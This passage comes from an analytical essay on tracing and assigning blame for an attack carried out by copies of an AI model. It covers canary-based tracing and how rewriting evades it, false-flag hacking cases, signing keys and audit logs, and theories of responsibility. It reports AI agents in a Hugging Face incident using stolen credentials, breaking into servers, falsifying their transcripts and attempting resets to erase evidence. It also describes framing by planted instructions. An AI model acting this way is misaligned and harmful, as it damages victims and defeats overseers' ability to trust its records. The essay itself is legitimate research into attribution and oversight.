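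where K is the secret set of k properties and m is the number required. With k = 5 and m = 4, a session matches if it contains at least four of the five. The operator may know the full list of possible properties, but it doesn't know which five the investigator chose.

The table shows the results with five planted properties. The required number was three for conversations and four for the other two types of agent. In general rephrasing, software reworded everything without information about the canaries. In informed rewriting, the software had the full list and altered every listed property it found.

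| Type of agent | Found, no rewriting | Found, general rephrasing | Found, informed rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches are unmarked sessions that happened to contain enough of the chosen properties. A stricter rule produces fewer false matches but also misses more marked sessions. For web scraping, requiring all five properties reduced false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but it also reduced the share of marked sessions found from 96.9% to 86.3%.

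Informed rewriting makes the attacker's agent less effective, because the planted properties are part of what the agent needs to understand. The hacking agents had to find a hidden string on practice websites, and succeeded in 46% of attempts on unmarked sites. With six planted properties they succeeded in 39% of attempts, and rewriting reduced this to 17%. An operator could instead discard any material that contains too many of the listed properties, but in a test with seven planted properties, this rule would also have discarded 43% of the hacking agents' ordinary sessions.

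The results for hacking agents are the most relevant to the bank and also the least certain. Chocron and colleagues measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice the reported one. The three reported shares of marked sessions found would fit 27, 26 and 20 out of 28, which suggests that the number of marked sessions may also have been small. The marked sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the software had more text in which to find a match. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen 3.5-9B.

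### What one match is worth

As with a model fingerprint, a match can be much less certain than the test's accuracy suggests. Suppose the bank plants five properties and a vendor had 1,000 sessions active in the time window, including the attacker's. At a false-match rate of 3.6%, about 36 of the other 999 sessions would match. The attacker's session would probably match too, but each matching session would have only about a 2.6% chance of being the attacker's.

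The likelihood ratio for a match is 96.4/3.6, or about 27. It falls to about 20 if the attacker uses informed rewriting, assuming the false-match rate stays the same.

The bank could improve on this by planting a fresh random set each time the attacker returned. Two matches in a row would raise the chance that a session was behind the attack from 0.1% to about 42%, and three to about 95%. These figures assume that false matches are independent, but they may not be, because a session that contains many ordinary properties will tend to match whichever five the bank picks. A unique string would be far better if the attacker didn't filter its input, so it would make sense to plant both.

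Chocron and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the gap they want to close. Hugging Face could have left a canary, a file containing a unique string, on a compromised server and asked the main vendors to search for the string. OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. But the agents also shared stolen files on their message board, so the string might have turned up in hundreds of transcripts. To find the run that took the file, investigators would have had to work out which run read the string first, and this might have been difficult without a time for each action.

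### Who could keep logs for a tenant?

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, such as a tenant that runs its own weights. Nobody has tested any kind of tracing on such a group, so what follows is reasoning about who would have which records.

| Who keeps the record | What it could contain | What it would probably leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's own harness | Every command and result of each run | Whether the copies altered it |
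| The company that rents out the hardware | Payments, connections and perhaps the contents of disks | Which of several copies on a machine acted |
| Network providers | When each machine connected to the bank | The same, or more if all the traffic uses one gateway |
| Outside services with accounts | Logins, uploads and downloads | Who was using a shared account |
| A vendor, if the copies sometimes call a hosted model | The text of those calls | Everything that the copies did with their own weights |

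The harness would have by far the most detailed record, but the copies control the harness, so they could alter or encrypt the record, or never write one. OpenAI's agents mostly failed to change the important records because OpenAI stored them outside the agents' containers. A tenant's logs would be trustworthy in the same way only if someone else stored them, and perhaps no one would have a reason to.

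The hardware company is better placed to help because it would know which machines were running and where they connected, though it might not be able to read encrypted disks. Getting the company to cooperate would be difficult, since it operates in a state that tolerates the tenant. It might also delete its records after a few weeks, before anyone asks for them.

Outside services may be easier to approach because many would be in other countries. OpenAI's agents could have kept everything on the package server in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI reported in its July updates that they also used four accounts on four services, one as a relay and another to store data. A tenant that wants to receive payments, register websites or pass on stolen files will probably need such accounts too. A court could order the companies that run these services to preserve their logs, even if the host state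 objected.

The bank could still plant canaries. There would be no vendor to search for them, but a canary might survive in a copy's notes or in a file it uploaded. Investigators could look for it months later if they got hold of a disk.

Suppose investigators have established that the attack came from one of the tenant's 200 copies, which run on 50 machines, four to each. Each copy starts with a 0.5% chance of being the one responsible. If a network provider's records show that only one machine connected to the bank during the break-in, each of the four copies on it has a 25% chance. If all the tenant's machines connect through a single gateway, the records don't show which machine connected to the bank, so each copy's chance stays at 0.5%.

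Now suppose the hardware company hands over that machine's disk, and one copy's notes contain a string that the bank had planted. If finding the string there is 90 times more likely when that copy carried out the attack than when one of its three neighbours did, the probability that it was the attacker rises from 25% to about 97%. If the four copies keep their notes in a shared folder, any of them could have saved the string there, and the probability stays at 25%.

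## Checking whether a third party has framed the tenant

Somebody else could have planted the bank's string in one copy's notes, even though it looks like strong evidence against that copy. An attacker who noticed the string at the bank might post it on a web page that the tenant's copies read, and one of them might save it. Evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work is called a false flag. There is no documented attempt to frame a group of AI copies, so the best guide is what human hackers have tried and how analysts caught them.

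### Three false flags and how analysts exposed them

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost their WiFi. Talos described clues that pointed to four different culprits. The malware looked for a file whose name resembled those that North Korea's Lazarus Group had used in attacks on banks, and it wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as one of that group's tools did. It shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by the Chinese group APT3, though that tool was built on a free password-stealing program. One function had previously appeared only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10. The malware also spread between machines in much the same way as NotPetya.

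A further clue that seemed to prove Lazarus responsible was forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, the Rich header, which lists the tools that built it. Kaspersky's researchers explain on Securelist, the company's research blog, that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware. But the header listed tools from the 1990s, and the program contained startup code that only a 2010 version of the tools produces, so someone must have copied the header. The researchers also found a variant that the attackers had apparently built less than two hours after hitting the Games' hotels. Its header looked genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

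In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included this one. Prosecutors described the attack as a failed false flag meant to blame North Korea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. The officers have not been convicted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), two of them worked on both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. If that is right, one of the four trails did lead to the culprits, but Talos couldn't tell from the malware which one.

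Turla, a hacking group widely believed to be Russian, used another group's real tools instead of imitating them. *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims*, published by the US intelligence agency NSA (2019), describes how Turla acquired two pieces of malware that were very likely Iranian, along with the encryption keys needed to control them. Turla also used an Iranian group's control panels to send its own tools to that group's victims. It put implants on the machines the Iranians ran their operations from, and took lists of victims, passwords and the code for building new versions of the malware. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, which worked on the advisory, said the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims.

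A single victim could hardly have noticed the substitution. Investigators who compared many victims saw that an address linked to Iranian hackers had sometimes installed an implant, and that machines linked to Turla had connected to the same implant later. Turla also scanned more than 3,500 addresses for an Iranian backdoor, which the people who had installed the backdoors wouldn't have needed to do. (The NSA describes Turla's aim as gathering intelligence, so misleading the victims may have been a side benefit.)

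In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV* reports that the security firm FireEye suspected the Russian hacking group APT28. The website where the hackers published material from the attack used the same block of internet addresses, server and registrar as APT28. France did not officially blame the GRU until 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service*.

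### What attackers plant

*Wave Your False Flags!* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) lists the evidence analysts commonly rely on: servers, tools, passwords, the choice of targets, the times recorded in files and the language of text inside malware. It gives examples of attackers tampering with several of these.

Some attempts to frame a third party are crude. A group called Cloud Atlas left Arabic text in the BlackBerry version of its malware and Hindi in the Android version, and sent its traffic through hacked home routers, mostly in South Korea. The makers of the spying tool Duqu 2.0 included the nickname of a known member of APT1, the Chinese army group that Mandiant had exposed. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade think this would fool only an investigator who did nothing more than search the web for the nickname, because APT1 would have needed the source code of the original Duqu to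 build Duqu 2.0.

Other attempts took more effort. The TigerMilk group, which attacked Peruvian institutions, signed its malware with the same stolen certificate as Stuxnet, the famous sabotage software. The certificate had expired, so it couldn't help the malware past security checks, and the two researchers can imagine no use for it except to shift blame. They don't know how the group got it. In 2012, when one of Turla's victims started to investigate, Turla installed a rare piece of Chinese malware, deleted its own and left. The victim's investigators spent many hours studying the Chinese malware.

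Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade think an attacker's choice of targets is harder to fake than most clues, since it reflects real interests and conflicts. But this reasoning fails for mercenary hackers with several clients, and it may not help much with a tenant whose interests nobody knows.

They also note that the CyberCaliphate had no history before its first attacks, which is odd for a group of activists. Checking for a history wouldn't work on AI copies, because every new line of instances lacks one.

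### Why shared weights make framing cheaper

The people who copied the Rich header had to study Lazarus malware closely, and the forgery still didn't match the program around it. Someone who wants to frame the tenant can avoid this problem by running the same model. The commands, the mistakes and the prose will all match the model's fingerprint because the model produced them, so an analyst will have no forgery to find.

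A reliable fingerprint can make framing more convincing. *AgentTrace* identified the right model more than 94% of the time, even when the model had instructions to deny its identity. That helps investigators rule out framers who use a different model, but not those who use the same weights. In that case, investigators who have learned to trust the fingerprint may be more inclined to believe a misleading match.

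The number of people who could frame the tenant depends on who has the model's weights. If the developer published them, anyone with suitable hardware could do it. If not, the suspects are the operators of the 800 copies elsewhere and anyone who has stolen the weights. A tenant that fine-tuned its copies in private is somewhat better protected, but tests often can't distinguish variants of one model, so an attacker might still be able to frame it using an ordinary copy.

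The framer can also get help from the model. The *Synthetic APTs* experiment found that an agent with the right instructions could imitate the documented techniques of five known hacking groups. A framer could give a copy everything publicly known about the tenant and ask what the tenant would do next. AI agents can also do the tedious parts of forgery. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020), a catalogue page that MITRE has since updated, lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder had Claude Code use a command that can change the times recorded on files.

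### Ranking evidence by what it costs to fake

Evidence that the tenant attacked the bank is stronger if a framer would have had trouble producing it. The table lists evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. This order is a judgement and would change if, for example, the tenant left its notes on an open server.

| Evidence | What a framer needs | What might expose the framer |
|---|---|---|
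| A name the agent gives | One line of instructions | Very little |
| Model fingerprint and writing style | The same weights | Private fine-tuning that the framer's copy lacks |
| The tenant's addresses | A relay on one of its machines, or a rented machine nearby | Incoming commands that match the outgoing ones |
| Passwords the tenant stole | The same passwords, stolen or bought | Use of a password before the tenant had it |
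| The tenant's private memory | Access to its stored notes | Notes that were already out of date |
| Control of the tenant's own machines | A lasting break-in | Traces of the framer's access |

Agents often give false model names without meaning to frame anyone, so a declared name is weak evidence. Network addresses are harder to fake because a break-in needs replies from the target. A framer can't just put the tenant's address on outgoing messages and has to send the traffic through one of the tenant's machines. But if investigators accept a match to a block of addresses, renting a machine from the same hosting company may be enough. Part of FireEye's evidence on the TV5Monde attack was a match of this kind.

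The passwords and memory of a particular line are much better evidence, but Turla took exactly these things from the Iranian group. A third party that breaks into one of the tenant's machines gets its addresses, and perhaps its passwords and notes.

A third party could also frame the tenant without faking any evidence, by hiding instructions on a page that one of the tenant's copies reads. The copy might then carry out the attack itself, and every address, key and log entry would be genuine. Investigators could identify the right copy but miss the person who planted the instructions, unless they found the page in the copy's context.

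### Traffic from the tenant's servers

Suppose that investigators know which model attacked the bank and start with a 20% chance that the tenant was responsible. The bank's logs show that the traffic came from the tenant's servers. If the tenant is guilty, investigators think there was a 50% chance that they would see this, since it might have hidden its route. If it is innocent, they think the chance was only 1%. The probability of guilt is then

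0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 93%

The 1% allows for mistakes in the logs and other accidents, but hardly at all for framing. If framing raises the chance of seeing this traffic from an innocent tenant to 10%, the result is

0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 56%

The logs are the same in both cases, but the likelihood ratio has fallen from 50 to 5 because the investigators changed their minds about what other people might do. If only one in eleven of the other possible attackers would have routed the attack through the tenant's servers, the chance of finding these logs with an innocent tenant is 10%, which is enough to cause this drop.

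How careful the tenant is also matters. If a competent tenant would leave such an obvious trail only 10% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. Kaspersky's researchers similarly thought the Lazarus header seemed too good to be true. But guilty attackers do make careless mistakes, so investigators need some idea of how the tenant has behaved in other attacks before they treat an obvious clue as suspicious.

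Extra clues add less than they seem to if one break-in could have supplied them all. If, besides the traffic, the bank finds a password that only the tenant had and a phrase from its private notes, an analyst who multiplied a ratio of 50 for each of the three clues would get a 99.997% probability of guilt. But a framer who controlled one of the tenant's machines could have produced all three. If a guilty tenant would leave all three half the time, and 1% of the other possible attackers would have framed it this way, the combined ratio is 50 and the probability is 93%, the same as for the traffic alone. To raise the probability, the investigators need a clue from somewhere the framer couldn't reach.

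### When a guilty tenant says that someone framed it

A guilty tenant could use all of these arguments in its own defence. If the bank knows only which model attacked it, the claim that another copy did it has an 80% chance of being true. The host state could make the same claim to avoid pressure to act.

After the Olympics attack, Talos warned that when outside analysts blame the wrong group, a guilty government can quote them to support its denial. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, argues that a false flag may succeed without fooling intelligence services, which have other sources, if it weakens public confidence in attribution and so the political will to respond. A tenant or its host might likewise only need to create enough doubt to discourage a response.

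A bare denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent tenants would both deny the attack. A specific claim is more useful because it can be checked. If the tenant says that someone broke into a server and used it as a relay, investigators can look for traces of the break-in and for commands that reached the server shortly before it sent matching ones to the bank.

Suppose a network provider's records show such commands coming from an unknown machine abroad. If investigators would expect this in 90% of cases where the tenant is innocent and its servers sent the traffic, but in only 5% where it is guilty, the probability of guilt falls from 56% to about 6%. But the tenant could rent the foreign machine itself and stage the break-in. If half of guilty tenants would do that, the probability falls only to 41%, so investigators would have to find out who rented the machine.

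The tenant's own logs wouldn't be conclusive either, since OpenAI's agents showed that a model can write false entries into its transcript. Refusing to hand over disks is somewhat suspicious, but a tenant innocent of the attack might also refuse, for instance to protect its passwords or hide another crime.

### Signing keys

An innocent tenant could clear itself more easily if it had set up an alibi before the attack. One proposal is to give every agent a private signing key and a public key that others can use to check its signatures. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, a short code that anyone can compute from the key but nobody can choose freely. The agent signs every request, and participating organisations refuse requests without a key. In a simulation, this stopped every attack by an outsider with no credentials, compared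 with 20% when the model's own refusal was the only defence. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also includes the agent's provider and a time in its identifier.

As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains, an attacker without the private key can't forge a signature. So if the bank accepts only signed requests and the attacker's requests carry another agent's signature, that counts in the tenant's favour. But an ordinary server doesn't require signatures, and an intruder has no reason to provide one. A hundred signed messages from a copy show only that something with its key was active elsewhere. The copy could also have been attacking the bank, because an instance can do several things at once or leave a script running.

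Keys are also easy to copy. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two copies of a model or an access key are cryptographically identical. They argue that only tying an instance to hardware can guarantee it is unique, for example by keeping its key in a chip that never releases it. Even then, if four copies on one machine can all get signatures from the chip, a signature identifies only the machine.

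Attestation tries to go further by having a trusted service or chip certify what is running. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, software that checks a program's user account, its packaged files and the machine it runs on before issuing a short-lived credential. It can tell apart thousands of running instances with the same configuration. But a tenant that runs the checking service can issue whatever credentials it likes. Attestation also shows only which program is running, not what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a scheme that includes a hash of the model's weights in its identity. The hash would expose a swapped model, but all 1,000 identical copies would share it.

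Few organisations are close to using any of this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. In April 2026, the security section of one leading draft standard was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

### Logs that others hold

A log is a better alibi if the copy can neither change it nor leave things out. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines what such a log would need. For every action of a chosen type, it must record which agent acted, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, so that neither the agent nor its operator can later deny or alter the entry without detection. Recording every action is the hard part for an alibi. Linking the entries with hashes protects existing entries,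 but something outside the copy's control has to make sure that each action gets one.

Du and Chen (2026) designed a system of this kind, *Audita*, for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. At regular intervals the system computes a single hash from all the new messages and links it to the previous one. The vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the hash, so they would notice if anyone rewrote the record.

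Du and Chen also show how a malicious agent can frame an innocent one without forging anything. The malicious agent sends a harmful command only when the innocent agent has sent some ordinary message, and it cites that message as its reason. If investigators rerun the events without the message, the harm doesn't occur, so the innocent agent really was a cause. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if its own signed conduct broke a rule that applied to it, and they prove that an agent that follows its rules can't be found culpable. Deleting records doesn't clear anyone, because the system traces the added uncertainty to whoever wrote the missing messages.

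The proof assumes that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. Turla's operation would have broken the first assumption, and a tenant could easily break the second by opening an unrecorded connection to the bank. The system would work much better for a company that wants to show which of its own agents caused an accident.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) aims to let outsiders check an agent's output without trusting the machine it runs on. In one method, an independent notary confirms what a model or data service sent over an encrypted connection. The tenant could use this to prove that a particular copy received a particular answer at 14:05, but not that the copy was doing nothing else at the time.

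Logs held by others are also useful only if their holders are willing to check them and share what they find. Lee (2026) complains in *Dark models* that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products. He also describes a four-day attack in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. The security firm that analysed the attack couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. An innocent group running the same model could have kept perfect records and still found nobody to supply the rest of the evidence.

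### Metered computing power and captured traffic

The company that rents hardware to the tenant might record how hard each chip was working. If the records show that all 50 machines were off during the break-in, none of the 200 copies was running on them. If the machines were on, the records are much less helpful, because one copy accounts for about 0.5% of the tenant's work, or a quarter of one machine's, and a copy that attacked the bank instead of doing its usual job might not change the total. There seems to be no published test of using such records as an alibi for AI agents.

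A complete recording of the tenant's network traffic would be stronger evidence. It could show that none of the tenant's machines connected directly to the bank during the attack, or support a claim of framing by showing who was sending commands to a server. But an attacker can reach the bank through a relay, so investigators would have to account for every outgoing connection, many of them encrypted. They would also need to trust whoever made the recording. A network company in the host state may be under pressure to protect the tenant, and a rival state that taps the cable may want the tenant blamed.

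### Copies elsewhere

These alibis cover only particular keys, machines or connections, not a copy that the tenant runs elsewhere. The tenant could rent a server abroad under a false name, load the same weights and a copy of its notes, and tell the new instance to rob the bank. Its 200 known copies would still have truthful logs, matching power records and no contact with the bank.

The value of an alibi depends on how often a guilty tenant would use an outside copy. Suppose investigators know only which model was used in the attack, and put the probability that the tenant was behind it at 20%. They then get a perfect alibi for all 200 of the tenant's copies. If a guilty tenant would use an outside copy 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 7%. A guilty tenant that knows others are recording its machines might use an outside copy 90% of the time, in which case the probability falls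 only to about 18%.

To connect the tenant to an outside copy, investigators would have to look for instructions the tenant sent, the payment for the server, or private notes that both had. A framer might have planted the notes, but a payment from an account the tenant has used for months would be harder to attribute to a framer.

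## Whether one copy is responsible for what another did

Suppose the payment records prove reliable, and investigators establish that a copy on a server the tenant rented abroad robbed the bank. The 200 known copies have good alibis. Whether any of them shares the blame then depends on which copies count as the same agent, not on finding more evidence. Courts can normally skip this question because each person has one body, with one set of memories and intentions.

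*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls this the individuation problem, meaning the problem of deciding which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Even someone who thinks an AI's mind is only a useful fiction has to decide where one such mind ends and the next begins. For the bank, the candidates are the weights, the instance, a coordinated group of copies, or whichever unit a court can usefully punish. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to all of them because hundreds of copies there faced much the same choice.

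### Blaming the weights

All 1,000 copies share the weights that produced the robbery. If any of them would probably have done the same with the same context, it was only luck that this copy had the opportunity. On this view, the fault lies in the shared weights.

The figures from July 2026 seem to support this. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack took off, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. The overall figure is lower, about 700 out of 1,200, but it includes agents that had stopped running before then. The agents also had similar reasons for joining. An AI analysis of 100 that joined in the peak hour found that 97 did so to get information about the scoring system or access to it, and 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts.

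But the agents shared much more than their weights. They had the same kind of task, often an impossible one, and read the same announcements on the same board. They also influenced each other's decisions. One agent reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A 90% rate among agents that can see each other joining is weaker evidence of a shared disposition than the same rate among agents that can't.

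The attackers also ran on two different models. This counts against blaming a single set of weights, although OpenAI made both models and may have trained the same tendency into them. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases.

The two models may have behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for the board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. If both figures are roughly right, around 35 of the 122 Sol agents joined the attack (29%), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 agents running the research model (62%). This is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and the difference could mean only that more of the Sol agents had finished before the attack began. A proper test would start both models from the same contexts, with and without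 the board.

Suppose such a test showed that 90% of copies would have robbed the bank in the robber's place. If we blamed copies for what they would have done, we would convict 900 of them, including about 720 outside the tenant that have never contacted the bank. With people, we punish only the officials who took a bribe, even if most would take a large enough one. A shared disposition is a poor reason to blame a copy that did nothing, but it's a good reason for the developer to retrain the model and warn its users, and perhaps for holding the developer liable for a defective product.

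### Blaming the instance

Criminal law usually asks what the accused knew, intended and could control. An AI agent's knowledge, intentions and control depend heavily on its context, so two instances with the same weights can differ in all three.

Many of the agents in the attack knew that they were exceeding their task. At least one refused to take part after concluding that another agent was uploading malicious datasets. A different agent held a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided that doing so would be unethical, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third had found a way to send email from a hacked machine and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agents dropped the idea. The vetoing agent's handle matches that of the agent that had found the stolen credentials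 and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so it seems to have been willing to help with the break-in but not to email a stranger.

These differences favour judging each instance by its own conduct, but Wijk and colleagues don't report which model the refusing agent ran on. About 50 of the 533 agents may have stayed out of the attack, and most of them could have been busy with something else. Chance may also have played a part. If someone restarted the refusing agent ten times from the same point and it joined the attack nine times, we could infer little from its refusal about what it would do next. Even then, this instance didn't attack anyone, and blame normally depends on what an instance did.

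Blaming individual copies is less convincing when none had enough information about the attack to be guilty. A tenant could divide an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as the spies who used Claude did. One copy might ask for a list of a bank's servers, another test a password and a third move some files, each treating its task as routine maintenance. Investigators can blame a copy that handed out the tasks, but if the plan came from a vote or a shared document, they may find no individual copy to blame.

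An instance may also be gone within minutes of the crime. Investigators then need to know whether its successors inherit the blame.

### Copying before and after the act

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, called fission, for decades. Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a separate body, so that two people wake up with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Parfit concluded that psychological connection, such as memories and intentions that carry over, is what matters in survival, rather than identity. One person can have this connection to two later people at once.

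David Lewis tried to keep identity by treating a person as a series of stages spread over time and allowing two people to share some of them, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On his view, there were two people all along, who shared every stage up to the operation.

Suppose that an instance robs the bank at 14:05, and at 15:00 the tenant copies its whole context into a new instance. For Lewis, both instances committed the robbery, because it happened in the part of their histories that they share. On Parfit's view, both are as closely connected to the robbery as a single survivor would have been, whether or not either is identical with the robber. If responsibility follows that connection, each is fully responsible.

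If the tenant instead makes the copy at 14:00, before the robbery, and only one of the two instances goes on to rob the bank, the robbery is not part of the other instance's past, even though it has the same weights and almost the same memories. The other instance might still share the blame for a plan that existed before 14:00, especially if it did nothing to stop the robbery.

| What the tenant copied | What the new copy starts with | Does it inherit the robbery? |
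|---|---|---|
| The whole context, after the robbery | The plan, the decision and the memory | Yes |
| The whole context, after the planning but before the robbery | The plan | No, though it may share blame for the plan |
| The whole context, before any planning | The same character and earlier memories | No |
| The weights alone, at any time | The same dispositions | Only if the weights are to blame |

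The answer in the top row implies that if the tenant makes 100 copies after the robbery, there are 100 more culprits. This is less absurd than it sounds, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. Two people who commit a murder together are each fully guilty. A debt is a fixed amount, though, so if the bank lost $1 million, the copies owe it $1 million in total, however many there are.

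A second difficulty is that if responsibility depended on remembering the crime, a guilty copy could easily become innocent by deleting its memories. People can't escape blame by forgetting, and it would be strange to let copies do so.

The agent that lost its memory of some messages in a container reset is a harder case. It restarted from a point before it wrote them, so it is more like a copy made before the act than a person who has forgotten it, and on either Parfit's or Lewis's view it's hard to blame it for those messages. An agent that arranged its own reset to get rid of the evidence would be different, because it would have made that decision before the reset, and every copy that shared the decision could be blamed for it. Some agents did try to trigger resets for this purpose, apparently without success.

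Responsibility is harder to assign when instances pass notes to each other than when one is a full copy of another. A person who reads a burglar's diary doesn't become a burglar, and can tell reading about a break-in from remembering one. For a model, another agent's notes and its own memories may both arrive as text in the context. When the second PHASEONE agent received the first one's notes, it called that agent its predecessor and took over its projects, though the first agent was still running and hours later was testing a way to falsify its own transcript. It seems wrong to hold the second agent responsible for everything in the notes, but it is responsible for what it chose to continue. Similarly, a copy of the bank's robber that finds stolen money in its accounts would be responsible for spending it.

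Parfit also thought that someone might deserve less punishment for an old crime if few psychological connections to it remained. A line of instances could lose most of these connections within weeks. If each instance passes on 90% of what it received, only about 35% of the original material is left after ten handovers. It also matters which part survives, because a successor that has lost every detail of a bank robbery but kept the plan to rob more banks is still a threat.

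### When the group is the agent

Companies and governments can do things that none of their members decided to do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a group can be an agent in its own right, and that it is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

When a group votes, its decision may not match its members' views. Suppose three of the tenant's copies agree to attack the bank only if a software flaw will let them in and the tenant needs the money.

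| | Will the flaw work? | Is the money needed? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the copies vote on the two reasons and act on the result, they attack the bank even though two of the three think they shouldn't. Copies B and C can truthfully say they were against it. Blaming only copy A would also be odd, since it had just one of the three votes. List and Pettit would say the group is responsible, in addition to any blame its members deserve for their own part in the attack.

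Someone still has to decide which copies belong to the group. Pando, an aspen clone in Utah, has around 47,000 trunks with the same genes and a single root system. You can cut down one trunk without felling the others, but there is also a good case for calling the whole grove one organism. The tenant's 200 copies are like those trunks, provided that they share memory, money and plans. The 800 copies that other people run are more like a cutting planted in another valley, which would have Pando's genes but not its roots. A different model that works from the tenant's notes could belong to the group without sharing its weights.

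Copies might also act together without exchanging messages. If each one expects the others to reason as it does and to attack when a certain flaw becomes public, they could all attack on the same day with no plan for investigators to find. There is a loose parallel in people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. The two halves mostly go on cooperating after a lifetime of working together, and models that learned to handle parts of larger tasks might similarly keep acting as parts of a whole. This idea is speculative, though, and the two halves still share a body. Copies that attack at the same time also haven't necessarily acted jointly, just as two petrol stations that each raise prices because they expect the other to do so haven't necessarily agreed on anything.

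The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages and were in some ways well organised. They assigned owners to shared projects and could call for a hold or a veto. The second PHASEONE agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents took the lead during the attack itself, including JAN183411, which had been the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The group contained two models, but it could still be held responsible as a group, since a company can also employ different kinds of people.

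In other ways the board was not much like a company. Agents ignored holds, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. Of the 100 agents whose motives were analysed, only 25 had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 at least partly to help the others. Most seem to have joined because they saw something they wanted. The board had leaders and rules but no settled way to decide for everyone, so it resembled a loose criminal gang more than a company. In a gang, the organisers usually deserve more blame than people who took part only briefly.

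### Which unit would respond to punishment

All of these positions are about who deserves the blame. A court could instead ask whom it should punish to prevent the next robbery. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes this approach. It requires only that AIs pursue goals and change course when an action becomes a worse way to achieve them. They don't have to be conscious or deserve anything.

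They distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity means connecting an AI's action to the human behind it, as banks must do when they check who owns an account. Thick identity means dividing the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize those units.

Solving the thin problem isn't enough, in their view, because the human may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful and solvent owner can't watch every decision an agent makes, since the point of using one is not having to. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, when it was the employee who knew the plan and could most easily have prevented the killings.

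They illustrate the thick problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money to keep it from being seized. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

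The right way to count copies therefore depends on what they want, and Arbel and colleagues think that every simpler method will sometimes get this wrong:

- Counting by model fails because two instances of Claude can have conflicting goals, for example if one has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book the same traveller to Copenhagen. It also misses groups that mix several companies' models.
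- Counting by instance or conversation fails when an agent starts 17 copies of itself to do one job. If they all want the same result, stopping one of them is no penalty.
- Counting by hardware fails because one conversation can move between chips in different data centres.
- Counting by psychological continuity, in the tradition of John Locke, is closest to what they want. But it doesn't settle how much an agent can change before it becomes a different one, or which of two copies is the original. Nobody can read goals directly from a model's weights, and instances that behave alike may want different things.

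*Where is the Mind?* describes a similar standard, which is to look for units whose behaviour we can predict by attributing fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires to them, without dividing the system more finely than necessary.

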